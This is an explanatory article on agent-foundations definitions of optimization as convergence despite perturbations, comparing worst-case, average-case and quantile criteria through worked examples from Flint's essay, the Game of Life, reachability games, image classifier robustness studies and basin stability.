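# Worst-case and random perturbations in definitions of optimization as robust convergence

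## Optimization defined as convergence despite perturbations

In mathematics and engineering, to optimize is to find the best available value of something, such as the shortest route. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that tries to define goals, agents and optimizers precisely, use the word more broadly. They want a definition that covers a program minimizing a function, a crew building a house and a tree growing to full height, but excludes rocks and bottle caps. Under one family of definitions, a system optimizes if it reaches a small set of outcomes from many starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. The disturbances might be accidents, or an opponent might choose them to make the system fail. These definitions seldom specify which, although a system that copes well with accidents can fail against an opponent.

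The field has not settled on a formal definition of optimization. According to *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page from the research group Dovetail, people mostly feel that they know it when they see it.

### Flint's definition

*The ground of optimization* (2020), a much-discussed essay by Alex Flint, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of configurations, called the target set, from any point in a larger set, and continues to do so despite perturbations. A configuration is a complete state of the system, including whatever does the optimizing. For a computer running a program, this is the state of the whole machine, not only the number it is working on. The basin of attraction is the set of starting configurations from which the undisturbed system reaches the target set. A perturbation is a change to the configuration, or to its motion, that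 the system's own dynamics did not produce.

Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two by adjusting an estimate x to minimize (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. On each pass, the program calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), multiplies it by a step size of 0.001 and subtracts the result from x. At the first guess of 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The program repeats this until the slope is almost zero and x is near 1.41421. If someone uses a debugger to change the estimate to 10 mid-run, the slope becomes 3,920, the next two estimates are 6.08 and about 5.23, and the program eventually returns to the same answer. Most software doesn't recover from such changes. A web server, for example, will probably crash or return nonsense if someone overwrites a variable it is using.

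Flint puts every number the machine can represent into this program's basin, but the code as printed does not reach the positive square root of two from all of them. Estimates from slightly above 0 up to about 15.9 converge to it. At 0 the slope is zero, so the loop stops and returns 0. An estimate of −1 leads to the negative root, as does an estimate of 20, which overshoots to −11.84. Above about 22.4, each correction overshoots by more than the one before, and the numbers grow until the program fails.

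The program never fails on ordinary numbers between 1 and 15. It fails more than 99 times in 100 on numbers drawn at random from the standard 64-bit format, since nearly all of those are negative, enormous, or so close to 0 that the loop treats the slope as zero and stops. Someone who chooses an input to make the program fail needs only one attempt.

Physical systems fit the definition too. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and it still ends up there if someone shifts it or knocks it sideways. It is not robust to every change, since it would stay where it is if it were reshaped into a cube. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball without the robot, but a capable robot lifts the ball over. Flint concludes that the valley with the robot is the more robust system, and treats optimization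 as a matter of degree, from the ball alone up to systems like this one.

The robot also adds weaknesses that the ball alone did not have. Cutting a wire or flipping one critical bit of memory can disable the robot, and a sign error in the right line of code would make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint acknowledges these weaknesses and notes that microscopic changes can now make the valley fail in more ways than before. The robot therefore makes the system more robust to barriers and displacements of the ball, but less robust to someone who can alter one bit of the robot's memory.

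Some systems fail the test. If someone moves one of several balls bouncing around a billiard table, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement from the one they would have reached. A satellite nudged out of its orbit stays in the new one. A harder case is the bottle cap, which Daniel Filan posed in 2018 as a problem for definitions of optimization. A cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, and the arrangements with all the water inside are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements. Some definitions would therefore count the cap as an optimizer. Flint's does not, because the undisturbed system only stays in its target set and never moves toward it from outside, so the basin and the target set coincide. The system also fails under perturbation, since nothing brings back a molecule placed outside the bottle. Flint observes that these two failures are the same, because any tendency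 to bring stray molecules back would make the basin larger than the target set.

Similar ideas appeared earlier in philosophy. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), which concerns goal-directed behavior in organisms, borrows two features of such behavior from the philosopher Ernest Nagel: plasticity (reaching the same end from different starting points) and persistence (returning to a course after a perturbation). These correspond closely to the two halves of Flint's definition.

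### Robustness and improbability

Flint measures robustness by the number of dimensions along which someone can perturb the system without changing where it tends to go, and by how large a perturbation it can absorb along them. For example, a self-driving car may recover when someone moves it to a different spot on the road, but not when someone alters the part of its computer's memory that holds critical code.

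Flint's second question can have more than one answer even in one dimension. Once the square-root program has settled near 1.414, it tolerates an upward change of more than 14 but a downward change of less than 1.42. Which figure is better depends on what causes the perturbation. Neither of Flint's questions covers how often a perturbation occurs or what selects it.

An earlier measure leaves perturbations out of the calculation altogether. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from an agent's ranking of possible outcomes and asks how small a target the agent has hit. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that actually came about, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The result, p, is the chance of doing equally well by picking an outcome at random. Optimization power, in bits, is

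log₂(1/p).

An outcome in the top 1/1,024 of the possibilities scores 10 bits, and one in the top millionth scores about 20. If outcomes are not equally likely to begin with, the score is calculated from their probabilities instead of by counting them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes these initial probabilities explicit as a default distribution, which can represent what would happen if the agent did nothing.

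The two measures can give very different results. A billiards trick shot that sinks every ball scores many bits because that outcome is very improbable under random selection. But moving one ball a few millimeters before the stroke makes the trick fail, so it hardly counts as optimization under Flint's definition. A heating system that keeps a room within the middle quarter of its possible temperatures scores only two bits, but it can keep working even if people open windows all day.

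Yudkowsky's measure uses chance only to describe what would happen without an optimizer, as a baseline for judging the result. The measure doesn't involve perturbing the system. Yudkowsky comes closer to Flint in a side remark, where he suggests that it helps to explain something as optimization when our ability to perturb a system prevents us from predicting its intermediate steps but not its narrow final result. This is nearly Flint's criterion, though Yudkowsky presents it as a test of what observers can predict and Flint as a property of the system. The remark also doesn't specify how the observers choose their perturbations.

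Flint's wording is ambiguous about whether a system may occasionally fail to converge, since "tendency" allows this but "any" starting point in the basin does not. "Despite perturbations" could mean despite all of them, on average over them, or despite most of them, and the same system can count as optimizing under one formal version of these readings but not another.

### Whether the clause adds anything

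Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the essay for the *2020 Review* of the online forum LessWrong, thought the definition's mention of perturbations was redundant. By definition, the system reaches the target set from every configuration in its basin, so if a perturbation moves it to another configuration in the basin, it will still reach the target set. Kosoy concluded that Flint had redescribed what dynamical systems theory already calls an attractor, a set of states toward which a system evolves from a wide range of starting conditions. Her larger complaint was that agency requires learning as well as convergence.

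Flint had noted the resemblance, and Dovetail accepts its consequence. *Defining optimization* counts attractors as optimizers, though not very interesting ones, and looks for the interesting cases among agents. Kosoy's argument is correct for one perturbation, or for any finite number followed by a long enough undisturbed period, provided that the system is inside the basin when the perturbations stop.

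Both provisos can fail. A push can carry the system out of the basin, as overwriting the estimate with 0 does, and then the definition of the basin no longer guarantees anything. In that case the clause adds to the definition, because it must specify which pushes count. Even if two basins have the same area, one ball may stay in its basin after any shove of up to a meter, while a shove of a centimeter sends the other over the rim.

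Pushes can also recur on every pass. Someone who resets the estimate to 10 each time keeps it in the basin but prevents it from converging. With smaller pushes, the outcome depends on how their direction is chosen. Suppose the loop has no stopping rule, the estimate has settled at the square root of two, and someone then adds or subtracts 0.01 on every pass. If a fair coin decides the sign each time, the program's corrections mostly keep up. The estimate wanders around the right answer, typically within about 0.06 of it, and would take far longer than any practical run to cross zero. If someone subtracts 0.01 every time, the estimate slides downward, because between zero and the square root of two the slope never restores more than about 0.0044 per pass. The estimate crosses zero after roughly 200 passes, and if the pushes then stop, it settles on the negative root.

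The pushes have the same size and frequency in both runs. The runs differ only in how the sign of each push is chosen, which Flint's definition does not specify.

### What selects the perturbations

A perturbation class is the set of perturbations that a definition allows, with limits on their size, number and place. An adversary is a process that selects perturbations from this class to make the system miss its target set. It need not be a person or have a mind, and it may be weak if the class allows few perturbations.

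In a comment under Flint's essay, Richard Ngo recalled that the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes several types of perturbation, including random and adversarial ones, and calls a system more agentic the more types it can withstand. Ngo could not remember where Dennett wrote this, but guessed it was in *The Intentional Stance*. The passage remains untraced, so the attribution rests on Ngo's memory. In a lecture, Dennett (2019) describes a related thought experiment, developed with Keith Frankish, in which they move the human pilot's controls for a remote-controlled drone on board step by step, until no agent but the drone itself controls it. The thought experiment is about who controls the drone and does not rank types of perturbation.

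Ranking robustness to worst-case perturbations above robustness to random ones makes sense only if both kinds of perturbation come from the same class. A system that survives everything an adversary can select from a class will also survive random draws from it, but the reverse does not follow. If the classes differ, robustness to random perturbations can be the stronger property. For example, a ball in a valley is less threatened by an adversary who can only breathe on it than by a random earthquake.

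Perturbations are also hard to limit by size. Ngo also pointed out that flicking an off switch is a tiny physical change that can end a system's optimizing, and argued that measuring perturbations usefully may require knowing beforehand which part of the system does the optimizing. Flint had hoped to avoid separating the optimizer from the rest of the system by treating the system as a whole.

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar made the class of perturbations explicit in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell with two or three live neighbors, counting diagonals, survives to the next step, and any other live cell dies. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive. Krakovna and Kumar place a pattern in a context, which is an arrangement of the rest of the grid. They call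 the pattern robust for a target within a set of contexts if it reaches the target in every one of them, which makes this a worst-case definition.

They also put the perturbations in the starting context instead of intervening partway through. A context may include a small traveling pattern, called a glider, that is already on its way to hit the object some steps later. An adversary loses little by having to choose the context at the start, because the game has no randomness and the adversary can predict every later collision.

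Whether a system counts as optimizing then depends on which contexts the set contains. Krakovna and Kumar at first counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because a few stray live cells die out and leave it empty again. They withdrew the example when they realized that any finite pattern would also count if the only perturbations were a few stray cells in its empty surroundings.

In Conway's Game of Life, the counterpart to the bottle cap is the block, a two-by-two square of live cells that stays unchanged if nothing disturbs it. A commenter called Oscar pointed out that the block survives the loss of any one of its cells. The three remaining cells each have two live neighbors, so they stay alive, and the empty corner has exactly three, so it comes back to life in the next step, whichever cell an adversary removes.

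By contrast, adding a live cell on any of the twelve empty squares that touch the block destroys it, so nobody has to search for a weak spot. A new cell on any of the eight squares along its sides kills the whole pattern within four steps, and one on any of the four at its corners turns the block into a different stable shape, the five-cell "boat". When another commenter asked whether the block was robust, one of the authors cited Oscar's comment and concluded that most random perturbations overlapping the block would probably destroy it.

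If the target is the original block, the block passes even the worst-case test when the only perturbations allowed are single deletions, and never recovers when the only ones allowed are single additions next to it. If any one cell in the four-by-four patch around the block can be changed, it recovers in 4 of the 16 cases. It therefore fails the worst-case test for this larger class, but recovers a quarter of the time when the cell is chosen uniformly at random.

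## Three criteria: always, on average, usually

A little notation turns the three readings of Flint's "despite perturbations" (all of them, on average or most of them) into exact criteria. Let x(t) be the configuration at step t, and let w(t) be the perturbation at that step, which may be no perturbation at all. A rule F then gives the next configuration:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), w(t)).

Together, the starting configuration x and the whole sequence of perturbations w determine everything that happens to the system. They therefore also determine a success score, S(x, w). The simplest score is 1 if the system reaches its target set and 0 if it does not. A finer one might reflect how close the system comes, or how long it takes. If W is the perturbation class, there are three obvious ways to turn these scores into one number:

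- Worst case: the infimum (greatest lower bound) of S(x, w) over every w in W. If W is finite, this is simply the lowest score.
- Average case: the expected value of S(x, w) when w follows a stated probability distribution on W.
- Quantile: the highest score that the system reaches with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the share of perturbations that the assessor is willing to disregard.

The "always" criterion requires only a class of perturbations. The "on average" and "usually" criteria also require a probability distribution over that class, and changing the distribution can change whether the same system counts as optimizing.

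When success is binary, the average is the probability of success, and the quantile criterion sets a threshold on that probability. With α at 5%, for example, the system passes if it succeeds with probability at least 0.95. The worst-case criterion is nearly the same as requiring a probability of exactly 1, but the two can differ because a failure can be possible and still have probability zero. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) describes adversarial tests of classifiers as checking only whether the success rate under noise is below one, regardless of how far below.

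A definition must also specify a quantifier over starting points. Flint's definition covers "any" point in the basin, which is a worst case, whereas experiments with trained systems usually average over starting points.

*Robust Constraint*, an undated and unfinished draft from agent foundations, gives a worst-case definition, like Krakovna and Kumar's for the Game of Life. Someone imposes a set of constraints on a system, and a "possibilistic" transition rule, which lists the possible next states without giving probabilities, runs for t steps from all the states compatible with those constraints. The constraints are robust to degree p if every state that could result scores at least p. The draft mentions a probabilistic rule only as a possible extension. It criticizes Flint's definition as far too lenient, since it admits a ball rolling downhill, but goes further than Flint on robustness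 and holds that all optimization is robust optimization.

### Four states

A system with four states is enough to separate the criteria. State 0 is the target, state 3 is a dead end, and the system stays in either once it arrives. From states 1 and 2, it moves down one state per step unless a push moves it up one. Without pushes, it reaches the target from either state.

Suppose that a push comes at each step with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and write h₁ and h₂ for the chances of reaching the target from states 1 and 2. From state 1 the system either arrives at once or moves to state 2. From state 2 it either moves to state 1 or is lost. Hence

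h₁ = 0.9 + 0.1h₂ and h₂ = 0.9h₁,

which gives h₁ = 0.9/0.91, or about 0.989, and h₂ = 0.81/0.91, or about 0.890. With α at 5%, state 1 passes the quantile criterion and state 2 fails. With α at 1% both fail, state 1 by a tenth of a percentage point.

An adversary who can push at every step can keep the system from reaching the target from either state, with one push from state 2 or two in a row from state 1. The worst-case score is therefore 0 for both states, and it would still be 0 if random pushes came once in a million steps instead of once in ten. An adversary limited to one push can still stop the system from state 2 but not from state 1, because the push only moves the system to state 2, and it then moves down to the target.

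Suppose the dead end is removed, so that state 3 leads back to state 2 with or without a push. Starting from state 2, the system reaches the target in two steps with probability 0.81 and otherwise returns to state 2. The probability that it has not reached the target after 2n steps is therefore 0.19ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so under random pushes the system eventually reaches the target with probability one. An unlimited adversary can still keep it from the target forever by pushing whenever it is in state 2. Random pushes could follow the same pattern, but the probability that they do so forever is zero.

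The gap is just as wide with a deadline. If the system has to reach the target within ten steps of starting in state 2, random pushes make it late in about one run in 4,000. Each well-placed push delays it by two steps, so an adversary allowed five pushes can make it late every time.

### Working backward from the target

For finite systems, computer scientists can solve the worst-case problem exactly by treating it as a reachability game. Two players move along the arrows of a graph, one trying to reach a set of target positions and the other trying to avoid it. *Games on Graphs* (2024) explains how to solve the game by working backward from the targets. The algorithm starts with the target set, then adds every position where the first player can move into the set and every position where the opponent must move into it. It repeats this step until there is nothing left to add. The first player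 can force a win from any position in the final set, and the opponent can avoid the targets forever from any position outside it.

Confusingly, this final set is called the attractor, although it corresponds to a basin of attraction that withstands an opponent rather than to an attractor in dynamical systems theory. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of arrows, according to *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022). *On the Synthesis of Mobile Robots Algorithms* (2014) applies the method to designing programs that make robots gather on a ring.

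In the four-state system, the adversary makes all the choices. The winning set starts with only the target, state 0. State 1 has arrows to states 0 and 2, and the adversary can choose the arrow to 2, so state 1 is not added and the calculation ends with the target alone. The result changes if the adversary has a limited budget of pushes and each position includes the number left. From state 1 with one push left, the system goes either to the target or to state 2 with no pushes left. Both are winning, so state 1 with one push left is added to the set. State 2 with one push left is not added, because it still has an arrow to the dead end.

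Game theorists distinguish winning surely, where no possible course of play leads to a loss, from winning almost surely, which means winning with probability one. *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (2024) states as a known fact that the two winning regions are equal in reachability games with complete information. They differ in the example without the dead end, where the system wins almost surely but not surely, because the pushes there are random, while the opponent in those games chooses its moves. For systems with random moves, *Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* (2016) defines winning as success with probability one. A definition of optimization that uses the term "winning" from game theory therefore has to specify whether the perturbations are random or chosen by an opponent.

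Computer networks give a less artificial example. *Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization* (Devismes, Tixeuil and Yamashita, 2007) compares three guarantees for networks that may start in any configuration, for instance after a fault has scrambled their memories. A network is self-stabilizing if every possible run leads to correct behavior, probabilistically self-stabilizing if this happens with probability one, and weakly stabilizing if at least one possible run leads there. In all three cases the behavior must then stay correct. The scheduler, which decides which computers act next, corresponds to w. Devismes and colleagues call it an adversary under self-stabilization and a friend under weak stabilization.

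One of their examples is a ring of identical computers that should pass a single token around. Each computer keeps a counter that wraps around to zero, and it holds a token whenever its counter is not one more than its predecessor's. A fault can leave several tokens in circulation. If there are two, they merge when one catches up with the other. Suppose the ring has six computers and the two tokens start on opposite sides. A scheduler that moves them alternately keeps them apart forever. If the scheduler instead picks one at random for each move, they merge after nine moves on average.

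No deterministic program for identical computers can guarantee a return to a single token, because it has no way to break the symmetry between them. But Devismes and colleagues show how to turn any deterministic, weakly stabilizing program into one that stabilizes with probability one under a random scheduler. This works for the same reason as in the four-state system without the dead end. If there are finitely many configurations and each has a route to the target, a scheduler that gives every route some chance will eventually take one. The guarantees are equivalent if every computer that can act does so at every step, because a deterministic program then has only one possible run from each starting configuration.

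### Graded scores and the tail average

With graded scores, the criteria can disagree about which of two systems is better. Suppose 100 perturbations are equally likely. System A scores 1 under 90 of them, 0.5 under nine and 0 under the last one. System B scores 0.6 under all 100. The table also includes the tail average, the mean score over the worst stated fraction of cases.

| Criterion | System A | System B | Better system |
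|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.945 | 0.6 | A |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.6 | B |
| 5% quantile | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| 20% quantile | 1 | 0.6 | A |
| 5% tail average | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| 20% tail average | 0.725 | 0.6 | A |

B scores higher than A on both the quantile and the tail average when α is small, and A scores higher when α is larger, but the switch comes at different values of α. For the quantile, it comes at 10%, where A's score jumps from 0.5 to 1. A's tail average rises gradually and overtakes B's at 13.75%.

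The 5% tail average for A is the mean of its five lowest scores: one 0 and four 0.5s, or 0.4. This is also the result that A would get against a certain kind of limited adversary. Suppose the adversary cannot invent new perturbations but can make existing ones more likely. It may multiply each probability by at most 20, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. Each perturbation starts at 0.01, so the adversary can raise it to 0.2 at most. It does the most damage by giving 0.2 to each of the five worst and nothing to the rest, which makes the expected score

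0.2 × (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.4.

The same holds for any α, with a limit of 1/α in place of 20. The proof rests on a standard formula, which Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, give for losses, where high values are bad. Turned around for scores, it makes the tail average equal to the largest value, over all cut-offs c, of

c − E[max(c − S, 0)]/α.

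The expectation in this formula is the average shortfall below c. An adversary who multiplies probabilities by at most 1/α can multiply this shortfall by at most 1/α, so for each c, it cannot bring the expected score below the value the formula gives for that c. If the adversary puts all the probability on the worst cases, as above, the expected score equals the largest of these values. For A at 5%, the best cut-off is c = 0.5, and the formula gives 0.5 − 0.005/0.05 = 0.4.

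The tail average therefore lies between the other criteria. If α is 100%, the adversary may not raise any probability, so the tail average equals the ordinary average. As α shrinks toward zero, the tail average approaches the worst case among perturbations that can actually occur. In the original four-state system, which has a dead end, the chance of failure is 0.1/0.91 from state 2 and 0.01/0.91 from state 1. An adversary can make failure certain from state 2 if it may multiply probabilities by 9.1, but it needs a factor of 91 from state 1. The factor applies to whole sequences of pushes, not to each push separately.

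Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, had proposed a different scale. They raise each loss to a power q, take the average, and then take the q-th root:

(E[lossᑫ])^(1/q).

At q = 1 this is the average loss. As q grows, the largest losses count for more, and at q = ∞ only the largest counts. If the loss is 1 minus the score, B's result is 0.4 for every q. A's is 0.055 at q = 1, about 0.35 at q = 4 and about 0.42 at q = 5, so the criterion switches from favoring A to favoring B between 4 and 5. Robey and colleagues object that values of q are hard to choose or interpret. It is hard to see why anyone would choose 4 or 5 in advance, whereas α is easy to interpret as a share of perturbations.

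### Where each criterion breaks

If the class of perturbations is too broad, a worst-case criterion gives nearly every system the lowest possible score and can't distinguish good systems from bad ones. Rice and colleagues point out that the worst case is meaningless under Gaussian noise, for example, because the worst perturbation can be arbitrarily far from the starting point.

A commenter on the forum post *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* makes a similar point about machine learning. Problems are usually impossible to solve if everything is worst-case, so researchers have to choose which part of the environment to treat as worst-case, make statistical assumptions about the rest, and defend that choice on other grounds.

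A definition can have this problem even if it contains probabilities. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) proposes a theory of what makes something an agent, which includes a test of whether a system can keep itself going. A state passes if it is safe and the system can take some action after which every next state with nonzero probability also passes. In the original four-state system, with the dead end (state 3) as the only unsafe state, the test first rules out state 2, because a push leads from there to state 3, and then state 1, because a push leads from there to state 2. This leaves only the target, and the result is the same for any nonzero probability of a push.

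The average has the opposite weakness, since it can hide rare failures. System A averages 0.945 even though one perturbation reduces its score to 0. This hardly matters if perturbations happen by accident, but if an adversary can find that perturbation and repeat it, A scores 0 every time. How hard the adversary has to search depends on what it knows about the system.

An average does limit how common large failures can be. A's score is on average 0.055 below perfect, so it can fall short by 0.5 or more under at most 11% of perturbations (the actual figure is 10%). But this limit holds only for the distribution of perturbations used to compute the average. If pushes in the original four-state system occur with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, the chance of success from state 2 falls from 89% to 33%.

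The quantile does not depend on how low the scores beyond its cutoff are. If five of the 100 perturbations reduced A's score to 0, instead of just one, its 5% quantile would still be 0.5, but its 5% tail average would fall from 0.4 to 0. The tail average is therefore the safer measure for a system whose worst failures are much worse than its ordinary ones. Like the quantile, it needs a distribution, and it is harder to estimate because only five of 100 random trials fall in a 5% tail.

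Quantile criteria are also awkward to verify by testing. To be 95% confident that a system fails under fewer than 1% of perturbations, an assessor needs 299 random trials without a failure, and those trials cover only one starting point. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects that a guarantee over many starting points becomes a probability of a probability of a probability. The innermost is the chance that a perturbation causes a failure, the next is the share of starting points at which that chance is low enough, and the outermost is the assessor's confidence in the estimate. This nesting makes the result hard to interpret, but an assessor who wants a threshold at each starting point cannot use one overall average instead.

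### The criteria applied to image classifiers

Much of the evidence on how much the criteria differ in practice comes from image classifiers, which are programs that assign a label to a picture. The criteria apply directly to classifiers, even though a classifier does not converge on anything over time. The picture is x, a small change to its pixels is w, and the score is 1 if the label is correct.

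Robey and colleagues wanted classifiers that withstand most perturbations without the drawbacks of withstanding all of them. Optimizing a quantile directly is difficult, so they trained on the tail average of the losses, which is never smaller than the corresponding quantile. They compared the result with adversarial training, which uses the most harmful perturbations a search can find. The test pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and the perturbations could change each color value by up to 8/255 of its range.

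The classifier trained on the tail average labeled 93.8% of the pictures correctly under random perturbations, against 84.2% for a standard form of adversarial training. On the quantile criterion, it labeled 88.6% of pictures correctly under at least 99% of perturbations, against 82.3%. The adversarially trained classifier did better when an attack searched for harmful perturbations, getting 47.1% right against 0.7%. A system can therefore meet a 99% criterion on most pictures and fail the worst-case criterion on almost all of them, even when both criteria use the same class of perturbations.

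The same researchers also prove that tolerating failure under even an arbitrarily small share of perturbations can change how much error robustness adds. In their model, a classifier uses a flat boundary to separate two overlapping clusters of data points in d dimensions. If the classifier must withstand every perturbation, the extra error from requiring robustness does not vanish as d grows, but if it may fail under some fixed share of them, however small, the extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

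Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later disputed part of the comparison. In *PRBench*, they tested 229 models and concluded that adversarial training usually improves robustness to random perturbations as well, while training on random perturbations does little against attacks. They also found that Robey and colleagues' code seemed to include pictures that the classifier had mislabeled before any perturbation. Among pictures it had labeled correctly, 98.0% met the 99% criterion after adversarial training and 92.6% after tail-average training. Dividing Robey and colleagues' own figures by each classifier's accuracy on undisturbed pictures also reverses the original order, giving roughly 97.6% for adversarial training and 94.4% for tail-average training.

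Both ways of counting are valid. A picture that the classifier mislabels without any perturbation is like a starting configuration outside the basin. Excluding such pictures measures how well the system's correct labels survive perturbation, which suits Flint's definition. Including them measures how often the system succeeds overall. Adversarial training does well on the first measure partly because it causes the classifier to mislabel some pictures even without perturbation, which removes them from the count. In one set of tests by Zhang and colleagues, it reduced accuracy on unperturbed pictures from 94.9% to 83.8%.

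Their results also show how much a random test depends on the size of the perturbations. At a limit of 0.03 of the color range, roughly the limit that Robey and colleagues used, a classifier with ordinary training kept 97.6% of its correct labels under uniform random noise, and an adversarially trained one kept 99.6%. At 0.12, the figures were 47.1% and 94.9%. The two classifiers looked almost equally robust under the smaller noise, but a strong attack with the same 0.03 limit left the ordinary classifier with no correct labels and the adversarially trained one with 46.3%.

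More recent training methods try to combine the approaches. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) search for harmful perturbations but give the most extreme ones less weight, so that rare, severe errors do not dominate training. In the exact version of their objective, the weights cancel the search's preference for harmful perturbations and leave the average loss under random noise, so the method is closer to the average case than its name suggests. They guarantee that the chance of a wrong label is at most the average loss divided by the smallest loss that any wrong label can have, a bound of the same form as the limit on A's large failures. They report that the method consistently improves success under random perturbations, as an average-case objective should.

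All of these averages depend on someone choosing the right distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, replace the single distribution with a set and take the lowest probability of success over that set. If the set contains only one distribution, this is the ordinary average. If it contains every distribution, including those that put all their probability on a single perturbation, they prove that the result equals the worst case. The 5% tail average fits the same scheme, with a set containing every distribution that gives no perturbation more than 20 times its original probability.

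Wang and colleagues searched for the worst distribution by training a small neural network to produce harmful noise. One CIFAR-10 classifier kept 97.2% of its correct labels under uniform noise of up to 16/255, but only 76.3% under the noise that the network learned to produce. A simple attack left 3.1%, and a stronger one left none. The search missed worse distributions, so 76.3% is not the true minimum over the set. The network could adapt its noise to both the picture and its label, but a more restricted version that could use only the label brought the same classifier down to 64.9%.

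## A single push: distance to the edge and size of the basin

The simplest perturbation of a system that has settled in its target set is a single sudden push with no further disturbance. The system fails only if the push moves it out of the basin of attraction, so an adversary pushes toward the nearest point on the basin's edge. If the push is random, the chance of recovery depends on how much of the surrounding space belongs to the basin.

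Dynamical systems theory has one measure for worst-case pushes and another for random ones. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths, 2015) introduced the stability threshold, which is the shortest distance from an attractor (here, the target set) to the boundary of its basin. No smaller push can dislodge the system, so the worst-case score stays perfect up to that size. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) calls this distance the minimal critical shock, but counts only displaced configurations that have a positive probability density. Basin stability is an average-case score, defined as the probability that the system returns after a push drawn from a stated distribution.

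The square-root program settles at 1.414, so its threshold is the distance down to 0, which is also 1.414. If the push is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, basin stability is about 57%, the share of pushes above −1.414. If pushes range only from −1 to 1, basin stability is 100%, though the threshold is the same.

Basin stability is easy to estimate by pushing the system at random N times and counting how often it returns. If the true value is S, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/N). Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016) point out in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* that this error does not depend on the number of dimensions. With 10,000 trials, the standard error for a basin stability of 0.9 is 0.003. The threshold is harder to estimate this way because it depends on a single point of the boundary, which random trials may never come near.

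### Searching for the nearest edge

Klinshov and colleagues find that point with a two-stage search. The first stage moves away from the attractor until the system no longer returns, then closes in on the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between a point inside the basin and a point outside. The second stage moves along the boundary. Each step heads toward the point on the boundary's tangent plane that is closest to the attractor. The search stops when the distance to the attractor no longer shrinks.

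This may be only a local minimum, so they repeat the search from other starting points and keep the shortest distance. The threshold is no larger than any push the search finds. The search can't rule out a nearer edge, although each repeat that ends at the same point makes a nearer edge less likely.

The first test case is a pendulum with friction and a constant driving force P. Engineers use similar models for generators in a power grid. The pendulum can hang still at an angle, which corresponds to a generator in step with the grid, or keep rotating, which corresponds to one that has fallen out of step. The shortest push that dislodges the hanging pendulum is in the direction of the force when P is below about 0.15 and against it when P is higher.

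Klinshov and colleagues also estimated basin stability separately for forward and backward pushes, allowing any angle and speeds up to 3. Backward pushes were clearly safer by this measure at every value of P, so basin stability did not reveal the switch at P = 0.15. They treat this as a failure of the measure, which is right if someone chooses the push. But if pushes are drawn at random from those ranges, forward pushes remain more dangerous above 0.15 because they dislodge the pendulum more often.

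Basin stability can also give little warning of a collapse. Morr and colleagues studied a predator-prey model in which the two populations coexist in a repeating cycle. As one parameter changes, the cycle meets the edge of its basin and disappears. Basin stability was still well above zero just before this happened. The distance from the cycle to the edge must reach zero when they meet, but the sampled estimates of it showed no clear decline beforehand. Morr and colleagues note that estimating this distance accurately takes many samples.

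### Why random pushes miss the weak spot

Suppose a system with N dimensions rests at a single point, its threshold is σ, and every push has size q and a random direction. The configurations that a push can reach form a sphere of radius q around the attractor. If q is smaller than σ, the whole sphere lies inside the basin. If q equals σ, the sphere touches the boundary.

When q is slightly larger than σ, a small cap of the sphere pokes through the boundary. The chance of escape is the cap's share of the sphere's surface. The cap sticks out by about q − σ. Near the point of contact, the gap between the sphere and the boundary changes with the square of the sideways distance, as it would between two parabolas, so the width of the cap is proportional to √(q − σ). The surface of the sphere has N − 1 dimensions, and the cap's area is therefore proportional to its width raised to the power N −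 1. Klinshov and colleagues conclude that

chance of escape ∝ (q − σ)^((N−1)/2).

Halving the excess over the threshold halves the chance of escape in three dimensions, but divides it by 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, in 101 dimensions. An adversary who knows the right direction succeeds with any excess, in any number of dimensions.

In one test network, as the links between nodes grew stronger, basin stability under pushes of size 0.8 seemed to reach 100% well before the threshold rose to 0.8. The remaining failures were visible only on a logarithmic scale, where they followed the predicted law. Random trials are therefore a poor way to find the threshold in many dimensions. Locating it within a margin ε takes a number of trials proportional to (1/ε)^((N−1)/2).

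### A flat edge in 10,000 dimensions

The scaling law applies only to pushes slightly above the threshold, and it gives the probability only up to a constant factor. If the boundary is flat, the probability is easy to calculate for a push of any size.

If a system has 10,000 dimensions and its basin has a flat edge at distance 1, an adversary can reach the edge with a push of size 1 aimed straight at it. A random push spreads over 10,000 perpendicular directions, only one of which leads straight to the edge. The push's component in that direction is close to normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or one hundredth, of the push's size. For a push of size 20, the standard deviation is therefore 0.2, and the push crosses the edge only if the component is at least five standard deviations above the mean.

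| Size of random push | Standard deviations needed | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | about 3 in 10 million |
| 30 | 3.3 | about 4 in 10,000 |
| 43 | 2.3 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 46% |

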